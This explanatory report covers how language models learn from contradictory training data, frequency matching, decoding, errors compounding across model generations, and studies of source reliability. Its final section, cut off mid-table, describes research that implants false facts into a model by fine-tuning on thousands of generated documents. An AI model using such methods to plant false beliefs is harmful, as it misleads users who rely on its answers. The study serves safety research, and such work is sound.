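# Whether language models can judge truth from their training data, and how errors build up when models learn from other models

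## How language models are trained, and what judging truth would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them mainly on text from the web, which mixes correct statements with outdated ones, rumours, jokes and mistakes. People still use the models as a source of facts, so it matters whether a model can judge truth from its training data or can only reproduce that mixture. The same question arises when models learn from text that other models wrote, because an error in one model's output can then become part of the next model's training data.

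### Pretraining

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. In an example from the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", and almost zero to "of". To write a reply, software picks one token using these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until an end marker comes up.

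Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start with random values. Models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters. A training program runs the network over a corpus that can reach tens of trillions of tokens. At every position, the network produces probabilities for the next token, and the program compares them with the actual next token. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. The resulting network is called a base model.

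The quantity that gradient descent pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. It is an average of surprisals, and the surprisal of a token, as Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, defines it, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. The cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a text of T tokens:

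loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t | all the tokens before t)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) works through the sentence "I really like chocolate". It gives the model the first three words and takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate", which is called the word's surprisal, then does the same at the other positions and averages the results. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is the number of bits needed to store the token for a reader who has the same model, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. Raschka uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the methods of modern AI as mostly ways of using what this one training process produces.

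The formula defines the right answer at each position as whatever token the text has there, whether or not the text is true. Developers therefore need no human labels at this stage. A page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia raises the probability of "Sydney", just as a correct page raises the probability of "Canberra". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the statements in the corpus carry no "true/false" labels. Developers do clean the corpus first, but the filters that Jurafsky and Martin list remove duplicate pages, boilerplate, adult content and toxic language without checking whether claims are accurate.

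A base model can still learn about the world. When it has to continue "The square root of 4 is", or supply the author of *A Room of One's Own*, storing the answer lowers its loss. It learns truths to the extent that the people who wrote its training text were right, and perhaps also because true statements fit together in ways that make them easier to predict.

### Post-training

A base model continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, and post-training lets the model access it.

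The current draft of Jurafsky and Martin describes three further training steps. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of instructions with suitable responses, but computes the loss only on the responses. In preference alignment, a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more probable and the other less probable. The last step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model tasks whose final answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and rewards the responses that pass.

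Judgments of quality enter here, and some of them are judgments of truth, but many are not. In one of the textbook's preference pairs, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the response marked as better contains the false claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. It won because the rejected response was just "Yes". Some "verifiable" prompts only constrain the form of the response. One example in the textbook is a question about whether the moon landing was government propaganda, where the response earns the reward if it contains any one of three set phrases meaning that the answer is yes, no or maybe.

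### A question with two answers in the data

Post-training works on probabilities that pretraining has already set, so it helps to see exactly what the pretraining loss asks for when a corpus disagrees with itself. Take a question to which 70% of the texts give answer A and 30% give answer B, and suppose that nothing in the surrounding words distinguishes one group of texts from the other. For simplicity, let each answer be a single token. If the model puts probability q on A and the rest on B, its average loss on this question is

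−0.7 × log₂(q) − 0.3 × log₂(1 − q)

| Probability on A | Probability on B | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.7. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), and the same algebra works for any other split, so the best prediction always gives each competing answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. This is called frequency matching. Near-certainty in A raises the average loss because B still appears three times in ten. A model that gave B a probability of only 0.01 would have a loss of about 6.6 bits each time B appeared, and its average loss would be higher than if it had given A and B equal probability.

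The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. If B is right and A is a popular misconception, the loss is still lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. In real corpora, the words around a claim often hint at its source, so a model can learn different probabilities for a medical journal and a joke forum. A finite network also may not reach the minimum for every question. But when the text offers no other cues, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears.

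*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, derives a related property called calibration, which is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often it is right. If scaling up all the probabilities above some threshold, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would lower the loss, then training has not reached a minimum and further steps should make that correction. Base models are often calibrated, but post-training can undo this because reinforcement learning optimizes a reward instead of the cross-entropy. However, the derivation compares the model with the distribution of its training text, and the paper assumes that this text contains no errors. Even then, it predicts for separate statistical reasons that models will hallucinate, meaning that they will present plausible false statements as fact.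 If the text does contain errors, a model can match its distribution perfectly and still assign a probability of 0.7 to a false statement.

### From probabilities to answers

A user normally sees one answer, not the distribution behind it, and the software can choose that answer in different ways without changing the model's parameters. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. On the question above, it returns A every time, although the model's learned probability for A is only 0.7. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it returns A about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature can move sampling closer to greedy decoding. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 raises the probability of the leading answer.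 At 0.5 the 70/30 split becomes roughly 84/16, and at 0.1 answer B almost never appears.

A model's stated answers can therefore differ from the probabilities it learned, and they can be much more or less accurate than its training data even if it has learned only how often each answer appears. If A appears in 70% of the text and B in 30%, a model using greedy decoding always answers A, so it is always right if A is true and always wrong if B is true.

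*Transcendence* (2024) treats the training text as the output of a group of experts. It shows that a model that reproduces the distribution of their answers cannot outperform the best expert over many questions, but a model that picks the most likely answer can, because it is in effect taking a majority vote. If eleven people each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the method works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. If all eleven people copied from one faulty handbook, the majority would repeat its mistakes, and picking the most likely answer more reliably would only make those mistakes more consistent. Web text contains both isolated mistakes and widely copied ones, so we can infer little from this result about any particular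 fact unless we know how the errors about it arose.

### Three senses of judging truth

The claim that a model "can tell what is true" may be about its answers, its internal state, or a larger system that includes the model. Evidence that the claim holds for one of these is often weak evidence that it holds for another.

The first test is whether a model gives true answers more often than its training data do. The baseline is a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, builds corpora in which each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The baseline model would put exactly half of its probability on the correct solution, so a share reliably above half would need another explanation. The comparison has to count all the wrong answers together. If half of the texts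 are right and the other half is split evenly among five different errors, the right answer is five times as common as each error. Greedy decoding would then return the right answer every time, even from a model that only copies frequencies, so that would not show a preference for truth.

Whether the network's internal state distinguishes true statements from false ones is a separate question from what the model writes. As the network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read a property such as truth from these numbers. A probe could succeed on a model that still gives the popular wrong answer, if later computation doesn't use the distinction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model's predictions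 and its internal encoding sometimes disagreed. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data can also give many correct answers under greedy decoding without any internal mark of truth.

A model's output can also be checked from outside. A calculator can test a sum, a program can test code, and a person can look up a date. A verifier is any such check, human or automatic, that accepts or rejects a model's output before it is used in training. When reinforcement learning on mathematics problems makes a model more accurate, the answer key supplied the distinction between right and wrong, so the improvement does not show that text prediction found the truth by itself. Some of the improvement may well carry over to problems without a key, so outside checks during training can change both the model's later answers and its internal state.

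### What experiments count as true

In this report, as in ordinary use, a statement is true if it agrees with the world. Experiments usually need something easier to measure. Ravfogel and colleagues say that in their simplified setting, "truth" is the attribute that occurs frequently with a given subject in the training data. This setting is well suited to showing how an internal signal could arise, but it can't show whether the signal depends on what is true or on what is frequent in the data, because it treats the two as the same.

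The other common substitute for truth is whatever the experimenter has marked as correct. Krestnikov uses the word "truth" for correct mathematical derivations and for the factual accuracy of Wikipedia paragraphs, and adds that "models compress text, not reality." The substitute works well for the mathematics, since software checks each derivation. For Wikipedia, the "true" version is the original paragraph, and the "false" version is one in which a program has swapped the names, for instance by changing France to Japan throughout. An original paragraph that contains an error therefore still counts as true. This hardly matters for comparing kinds of corruption, but it matters a good deal for anyone who wants to know what a model would do with a mistake that nobody has noticed.

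### Teachers, students and generations

Synthetic data is text that a model writes and that is then used as training data. The model that writes it is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Distillation means training a student to imitate a particular teacher. A model can also become a teacher by accident, when people post its output on the web and a later crawl collects the pages. The student may then write text for training another model. Each round of training a model, having it write text, and using that text to help train the next model is called a generation. In a replace regime, each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, while in an accumulate regime it is added to the earlier data.

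In the 70/30 question, suppose the corpus holds 1,000 answers, 700 of them A and 300 B, and a teacher that has matched those frequencies writes 1,000 more. If the teacher samples, about 700 of the new answers are A, and the student gets much the same mixture as the teacher did. If it decodes greedily, all 1,000 are A. When these replace the original answers, the student's data contain no B. When they accumulate alongside the originals, the data contain 1,700 answers of A and 300 of B, so A's share rises from 70% to 85% in one generation. Greedy decoding therefore reduces or removes the rarer answer whether it is an error or the correct answer. The disappearance of rarer answers is one of the changes researchers mean by model collapse.

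## Which answer a model learns when its training data contradict each other

The 70/30 calculation describes a network that has reached the lowest possible loss. A real network has limited size and training, and one answer may be easier for it to learn than the other. If correct answers were usually easier, a model would give them more probability than their frequency in the text, and pretraining alone would slightly favour truth. Krestnikov tests this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The main experiments train small networks from scratch on mathematics in which right and wrong solutions are equally common, so frequency can't explain any preference for one over the other.

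### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format. The wrong solutions contain either random or coherent errors, and each model trains on only one kind of error. A random error is a plausible but arbitrary result in one step, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. It can't be predicted from the other errors in the corpus. Coherent errors come from applying one false rule to every problem of a type, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac, so anyone who has worked out the rule can predict every false answer.

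Pair accuracy measures whether a trained model gives more probability to the correct solution than to one false solution. The first version of the study relied on this score. It overstates the preference for truth when the errors are scattered, because a model that only matches frequencies splits half of its probability among many false answers, so the correct answer gets more probability than any one of them.

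The latest version therefore counts every false answer that the error generator could have written:

share of the correct answer = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(false 1) + p(false 2) + …)

Frequency matching gives 50% here, however many false answers there are. The table shows results for four model sizes, averaged over runs with different random starting values. In the "paired" corpus, every problem has both a right and a wrong solution. In the "unpaired" corpus, right and wrong solutions are equally common overall but aren't paired by problem.

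| Parameters | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, paired corpus: pair accuracy | 72% | 84% | 89% | 87% |
| Random errors, paired corpus: share | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Random errors, unpaired corpus: share | 50.2% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Coherent errors, unpaired corpus: share | 47.3% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

The results from the two corpora agree at 86 million parameters. The correct answer gains about nine points over its frequency when the errors are random, which is a real preference but much smaller than a pair accuracy of 87% suggests. The smaller models give the correct answer a low share because a network that can't yet do the algebra spreads its probability over many strings, nearly all of them wrong, and not because they favour falsehood. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a similar corpus with no errors. The correct answer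 should then have a share of 100%, and it reached 99.7% at 86M but only 64.1% at 3.5M. A shortfall that large could easily hide a small preference for truth in the smallest models.

The correct answer had no advantage over a coherent false rule at any model size. Its share on the paired corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%. The shortfall below 50% seems to come mostly from length, because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average and a shorter string has fewer tokens at which to lose probability. When both solutions had the same length, the correct answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

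The difference between random and coherent errors is larger when the models write their own answers. With greedy decoding, the 86M models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was already 15 points at 12M, although the share on the paired corpus showed no preference for truth at that size. Varied errors improve both greedy decoding and pair accuracy, so a model trained on them can answer more accurately even if the total probability it gives the truth is unchanged.

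### Errors with a pattern the model can learn

Krestnikov then trained larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on 500,000 texts and tested them on problems that were not in the training data. This experiment adds an intermediate kind of error, which follows a pattern that a model can learn but that is more complicated than a single false rule. The false answer to a multiplication is the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, determined by the last digit of one of the numbers. The shares below come from problems whose right and wrong solutions have the same length.

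| Errors in the training data | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| Coherent (one rule) | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Learnable pattern | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The advantage over random errors doesn't grow with model size across this range, but it may depend on the architecture. These five models use the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. A 413M-parameter model with the older GPT-2 architecture reached only 51.2% against random errors, too close to 50% to count as a preference.

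When the false answers follow a learnable pattern, the correct answer's share falls below its frequency. Krestnikov made the pattern harder to learn by changing what the offset depended on. When it depended on two or three digits instead of one, the models learned it less well, and the correct answer's share at 474M rose to about 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem in a way that no model learned, the share was 54.8%, almost the same as for random errors. The correct answer's share was therefore lower when the models could predict the false answer better.

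At 474M, the correct answer still held 65.1% when compared only with the false answer that the pattern selects, so it would be too strong to say that these models prefer the falsehood. Together with the earlier figure, this implies that the model put roughly 43% on the correct answer, a quarter on the selected false answer, and the remaining third on the other false answers. The model may just have been less sure of its arithmetic. Krestnikov can't rule this out, because the random and learnable corpora contained different problems and the saved results are ratios, which don't show the correct answer's absolute probability.

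### The compression argument

The study's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov originally proposed for these results. It starts from the link between prediction and compression, since compressing data well means finding a short description of it. A few rules of algebra can reproduce all 5,000 correct solutions, but no rule reproduces 5,000 random errors, so the network would have to memorise them one by one. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one. On this account, training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description, so it favours the true answers only when the errors have no structure of their own.

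The argument is attractive because it explains two results with one principle. It would also explain why models trained on the web get so much right even though nobody labels the true statements, because correct answers agree with each other while people make mistakes in many different ways. The argument also leads to a prediction beyond the original experiment. If description length is what matters, making a false system gradually more complicated should gradually strengthen the preference for truth.

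In the first version of the study, Krestnikov trained 3.5M-parameter models on corpora, varied the number of false rules per type of problem, and picked one of those rules at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 78% with two and 88% with ten. The second rule seemed to make the false system much harder to compress, because the model had to store which rule went with which problem.

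The correct answer's share of the probability gives a different result for the same models. It was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Adding a second rule only split the false half of the probability between two answers, which made each easier to beat. A later experiment varied the number of constants a single false rule had to store, from 1 to 64. At 86M, the correct answer's share against the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible false answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov had also compressed the text of right and wrong solutions with gzip, a standard compression program, and found that pair accuracy was higher where the difference in compressibility was larger. However, four of the nine data points came from the experiments with several rules, where adding rules raises both quantities. The positive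 relationship disappeared when the share was used instead of pair accuracy.

Krestnikov withdrew the first version's claims that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system's description, that this preference exists at every model size, and that coherent errors do better than chance. The latest version keeps compression as an interpretation that the experiments don't measure. That interpretation may still be partly right, because a learnable pattern of errors takes less space to store than random errors, but it is also easier to predict, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. But the evidence that seemed to point to compression in particular came from the way the models were scored.

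One result fits neither the original account nor the simpler rule that coherent errors go unfiltered. In the later experiment, a false rule with a single constant is as consistent as any other coherent error, yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86M and as much as 63.0% at 12M. The usual confounds don't explain this. The rule gives only one false answer per problem, so the false share isn't split among several answers, and the solutions differed in length by less than a twentieth of a token. Evidently, some simple false rules are harder for a network to learn than the true one, and nobody has identified why. Krestnikov also tried adding steps that check a falsely derived result against another kind of task. Pair accuracy rose from about 50% to between 60% and 71%, which could mean that models favor a false rule less when it conflicts with other material, but nobody has measured the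 correct answer's share in this case.

### When one answer is more common

When the training data contained truth and a coherent falsehood in equal numbers, the models had almost no reason to favor either. Krestnikov then changed the proportions, using the smallest model and one false rule. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model gave the false solution more probability in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when 70% were false, and 90% when 80% were false. Pair comparisons are fair here because each problem has only one false answer. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would give the more common solution more probability in every pair, so this model followed frequency imperfectly, but it showed no sign of continuing to favor true solutions as they became rarer.

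The correct answer can remain a model's most likely answer even when scattered errors outnumber it in the training data. In a version of the 86M experiment with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share would have been 20% if the model had matched the frequencies in its data, but it was 36.1%. That margin of about 16 points was up from about 6 with one error per correct solution. Part of the increase comes from differences in length, and Krestnikov concludes only that extra noise doesn't shrink the preference for correct answers.

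Earlier research found a similar tolerance in image classifiers. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 labels in every 101 were correct. The best network still classified 91% of test images correctly. Reaching 90% took about 2,000 correctly labelled examples when there were ten randomly labelled ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

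Label frequency explains this result, rather than an ability to find the truth. With 11 correct labels in 101, each wrong digit gets about 10, so the correct label is still the most common one for every image, and accuracy only counts the top answer. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version for errors spread evenly across the wrong classes. With K classes and enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, where the correct label and each wrong label each make up 10% of the labels. When Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others, the networks did well until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. A popular misconception can pass that point with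 far fewer total errors, because they all support the same answer.

Frequency also matters in models trained on ordinary text, though less neatly. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of pretraining for OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have released its training data and intermediate versions. They exchanged some of the documents and checked which facts the model learned. Removing documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", made the model less likely to learn it, and supplying such documents earlier made it learn the fact sooner. Even after the removal, accuracy on the affected facts was 31 to 67 points higher than always guessing the most common answer for that type of question. The learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either half, up to 44%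 of the data in that stretch. Because they changed the data themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between frequency and accuracy. It also shows that counting direct statements of a fact misses much of what teaches it.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracks a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining and finds the same loose relationship. The model recalled frequent facts better, but it also forgot some that had appeared over a thousand times between two checkpoints and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examines how popular knowledge competes with rarer knowledge, such as "Happy New Year" with "Happy Groundhog Day". Each tenfold increase in their relative popularity raised the rate of false answers by about the same amount. Both phrases are correct, so an imbalance can cause errors even when the text contains no contradiction.

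Models that have already learned the right answer give the wrong one more often when more of their later training text is false. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. When 10% of these texts contained the false version, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed mostly between a quarter and a third, so the models moved from the right answer to the wrong one without becoming noticeably more hesitant. They gave the false answer less often than it appeared in the new text, perhaps because of what they had learned before.

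### From formal mathematics to ordinary text

Krestnikov's controlled comparisons use small models without post-training, and mostly formal mathematics. The measurement is possible in mathematics because a program can list every false answer the error generator could have produced. This is rarely possible with ordinary text, as Krestnikov's own test on Wikipedia shows.

In that test, half of the paragraphs were originals and half had their names swapped, either at random or by a fixed scheme, such as always replacing France with Japan. Under the fixed scheme, the models gave the original more probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, so here too they did not favor it over a consistent substitution. Under random swapping, they favored the original in about 70% of pairs. The first version of the study presented this as a preference for truth, but the latest version draws no conclusion from it. A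 typical paragraph had eight names to replace, which allows so many false versions that a model that only matched frequencies would favor the original in nearly every pair.

Krestnikov tried to fix this by using paragraphs that contain a single name, where the possible replacements can be listed. Each paragraph had about 2,800 of them, and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia put only 5.6% of the counted probability on the correct name, so the measure was useless for random swaps at that scale. We have reasonable evidence that consistent falsehoods survive when models train on ordinary text, but no clean measurement of whether models give scattered falsehoods less probability there, as they do in mathematics.

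Contradictory claims can also coexist inside somewhat larger models. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the text included two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the university they attended. The researchers recorded each model's provisional prediction after every layer, which is one step of the network's computation, and compared it with the prediction of a model trained on only one version. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both models' predictions grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. The predictions of the model with consistent data then became almost completely certain, while those of the other began to split probability between competing answers. Pham and colleagues looked for components that settle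 such conflicts in general and found none. The two versions of a fact seemed to have separate circuits, roughly as one would expect if the network had stored both claims and had no procedure for judging between them.

### Misconceptions that many people share

Long before these experiments, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested what happens when many people repeat the same mistake. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people answer them wrongly because of a common false belief. The paper calls a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability under the training text. Learning the text better makes such errors more likely, whereas it should remove arithmetic slips.

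The best model tested, the largest version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Within the same family, larger models were generally less truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

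Two features of the benchmark could exaggerate this result. An answer such as "No comment" counts as truthful, so a small model can score well by being uninformative, and Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 had failed them. They partly addressed both problems. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow vague replies, and they did better than small models on questions with the same wording pattern but no misconception behind them. Imitation of the training text is therefore a plausible explanation, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the result as imitation.

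Krestnikov's models followed the falsehood under two conditions, and a popular superstition can meet both. The people who repeat it give the same wrong answer, and on some questions they may outnumber those who write the right one. The benchmark can't separate these causes, since nobody controlled how often each answer appeared in GPT-3's data. Its scores also come from 2021 models, most of which had only been pretrained. Lin and colleagues expected training on objectives other than imitation to improve truthfulness more than increasing model size alone. Their appendix included newer systems such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings, and WebGPT, which could search the web. The new methods improved the scores, but they remained far below the human participant's.

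## Whether models discount unreliable sources, and how planted falsehoods take hold

When the words around a claim hint at its source, a model can predict the text better by learning which claims tend to appear on which kinds of pages. It might also learn to give more weight to claims from the kinds of pages that are usually right.

### Groups of truthful writers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models separate truth from falsehood by recognizing groups of writers. People on the web who are usually right, though never about everything, may share habits such as a formal style and agreement on well-known facts. The paper calls this shared profile a truthful persona. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model infers which persona probably wrote the prompt and continues as that persona would, even on a subject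 where it has little other evidence.

If this is right, training a model on true answers about one subject should make it more truthful about others. The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant model, by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller dataset. They used true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, and tested the model on the other 164. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. After training on false answers instead, the figure fell to 10%. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning a correct answer about blood types and personality doesn't help with questions about weather and climate. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain either, since the same amount of training on two ordinary question sets didn't improve truthfulness.

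A shallower cue could explain part of the gain, because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and, as Joshi and colleagues point out, "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconception questions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. So outside TruthfulQA, there is better evidence that a model can pick up a general habit of answering falsely than one of answering truthfully.

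The researchers also trained small networks from scratch on equations, each beginning with a token that named the agent behind it. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. In one corpus, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others at most 20% of the time. The network then had to predict results for test agents on an operator missing from their training equations. It predicted true results for an agent that had been truthful with the other three operators. In another corpus, the agents with training equations for all four operators were each truthful on only two, with little overlap between agents. There the network predicted false results for the most truthful test agent, because the agent with the most similar record used the false meaning of the missing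 operator.

The network could not determine which meaning was true, because the researchers had assigned it at random. It had learned which agents agree with each other. People who repeat the same conspiracy theories also agree with each other, so a model could presumably learn their persona just as well and adopt it when a prompt resembles their writing. Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever agent the equation named. This suggests the network computed both answers before selecting one, which may be why Alpaca needed only a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions to get the full benefit.

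### Which texts a model learns from

Cues about a source can also act earlier, during training, by changing how much a model learns from a text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) prepared biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, such as birthplace and university, with each set written in a different style. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on equal numbers of biographies in each style, then counted how often it assigned higher probability to one style's details than to the other's. Because this comparison has only two candidate answers, it avoids the distortion that scattered errors caused in Krestnikov's pair accuracy.

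The model preferred details from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text in 64% of comparisons, and over those from social media posts in 61%. It preferred details from correctly spelled text over those from misspelled text in 60% of comparisons, and showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It still preferred newspapers to novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. In the Pythia family of open models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77% at 6.9 billion parameters.

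Li and colleagues think models learn to prefer newspapers to novels because newspaper-style text probably agrees more often with the rest of a pretraining corpus. They tested this idea with made-up newspaper names, which the model had not learned to trust or distrust in pretraining. For some of the invented people, extra biographies in a neutral style supported the details from one group of newspapers. The model then also favored that group on other people, for whom it had two conflicting reports and no extra evidence. The preference grew with the imbalance in support and disappeared when both groups had equal support. The same method could change the preference for newspapers over novels, which vanished when neutral biographies supported both equally and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels.

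Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect with meaningless cues. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on definitions, which stated whom an alias stood for, and on questions with answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, but a definition with the unreliable tag might state that an alias stood for Socrates while the answers described somebody else.

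In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded treating the tags differently, yet the model later answered questions better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Its training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so it had learned to predict them equally well but made more use of the reliably tagged ones when answering. The difference in answers was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and among Pythia models on this task it first became noticeable at one billion parameters. A partial explanation is that, after the first stage, the parameter changes that lower the loss on a definition are more likely to also improve answers about its alias if the definition has the reliable tag. The researchers don't know exactly what produces this alignment.

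The tag could also mislead the model. When the tag was right for 95% of the definitions in the first stage, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though questions in the same data contradicted the wrong definitions. However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with new definitions that had an unfamiliar tag than with those that had the reliable tag. The model may therefore have learned to discount the bad source more than to rely on the good one, but the researchers say they are unsure how to explain the result.

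In both studies, models relied more on a source when it agreed with other training text. Agreement is a good guide to truth only where most of the text is right, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings can provide the same kind of agreement. Anyone can also write a falsehood in the style of a newspaper. Both studies used artificial data and mostly fine-tuning, so we don't know how strong these effects are in the pretraining of a large model.

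### Sources named in a prompt

Most of the later research supplies the sources in a prompt. These experiments test whether newer models can use information about reliability, but they can't show how much a model learns from a source during training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

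Larger and newer models are better at telling true claims from false ones, according to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. The changes in their answers correlated very weakly with a source's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). Poor estimates of reliability were a large part of the problem. When the models rated each source before answering, the changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the external measure of reliability.

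Explicit warnings don't fix this. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were told to ignore an untrustworthy source when writing summaries, but none kept its claims out completely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved toward a suggested answer even when they were told that the predictor behind it was right 0% of the time. A track record may work better than a warning. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which models learned from past interactions how far to trust their peers.

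### Planting a false fact

A model might also reject a false claim because it conflicts with what the model already knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on falsehoods to test how far this protects them. They wanted to know whether developers could change a model's factual beliefs reliably enough to use the method in safety work.

Each false fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 varied documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mixture of these and 40,000 ordinary web documents. Including the web documents made Llama less likely to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations. The researchers did this separately for 24 facts at four levels of plausibility.

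| Grade | Example of a planted claim | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
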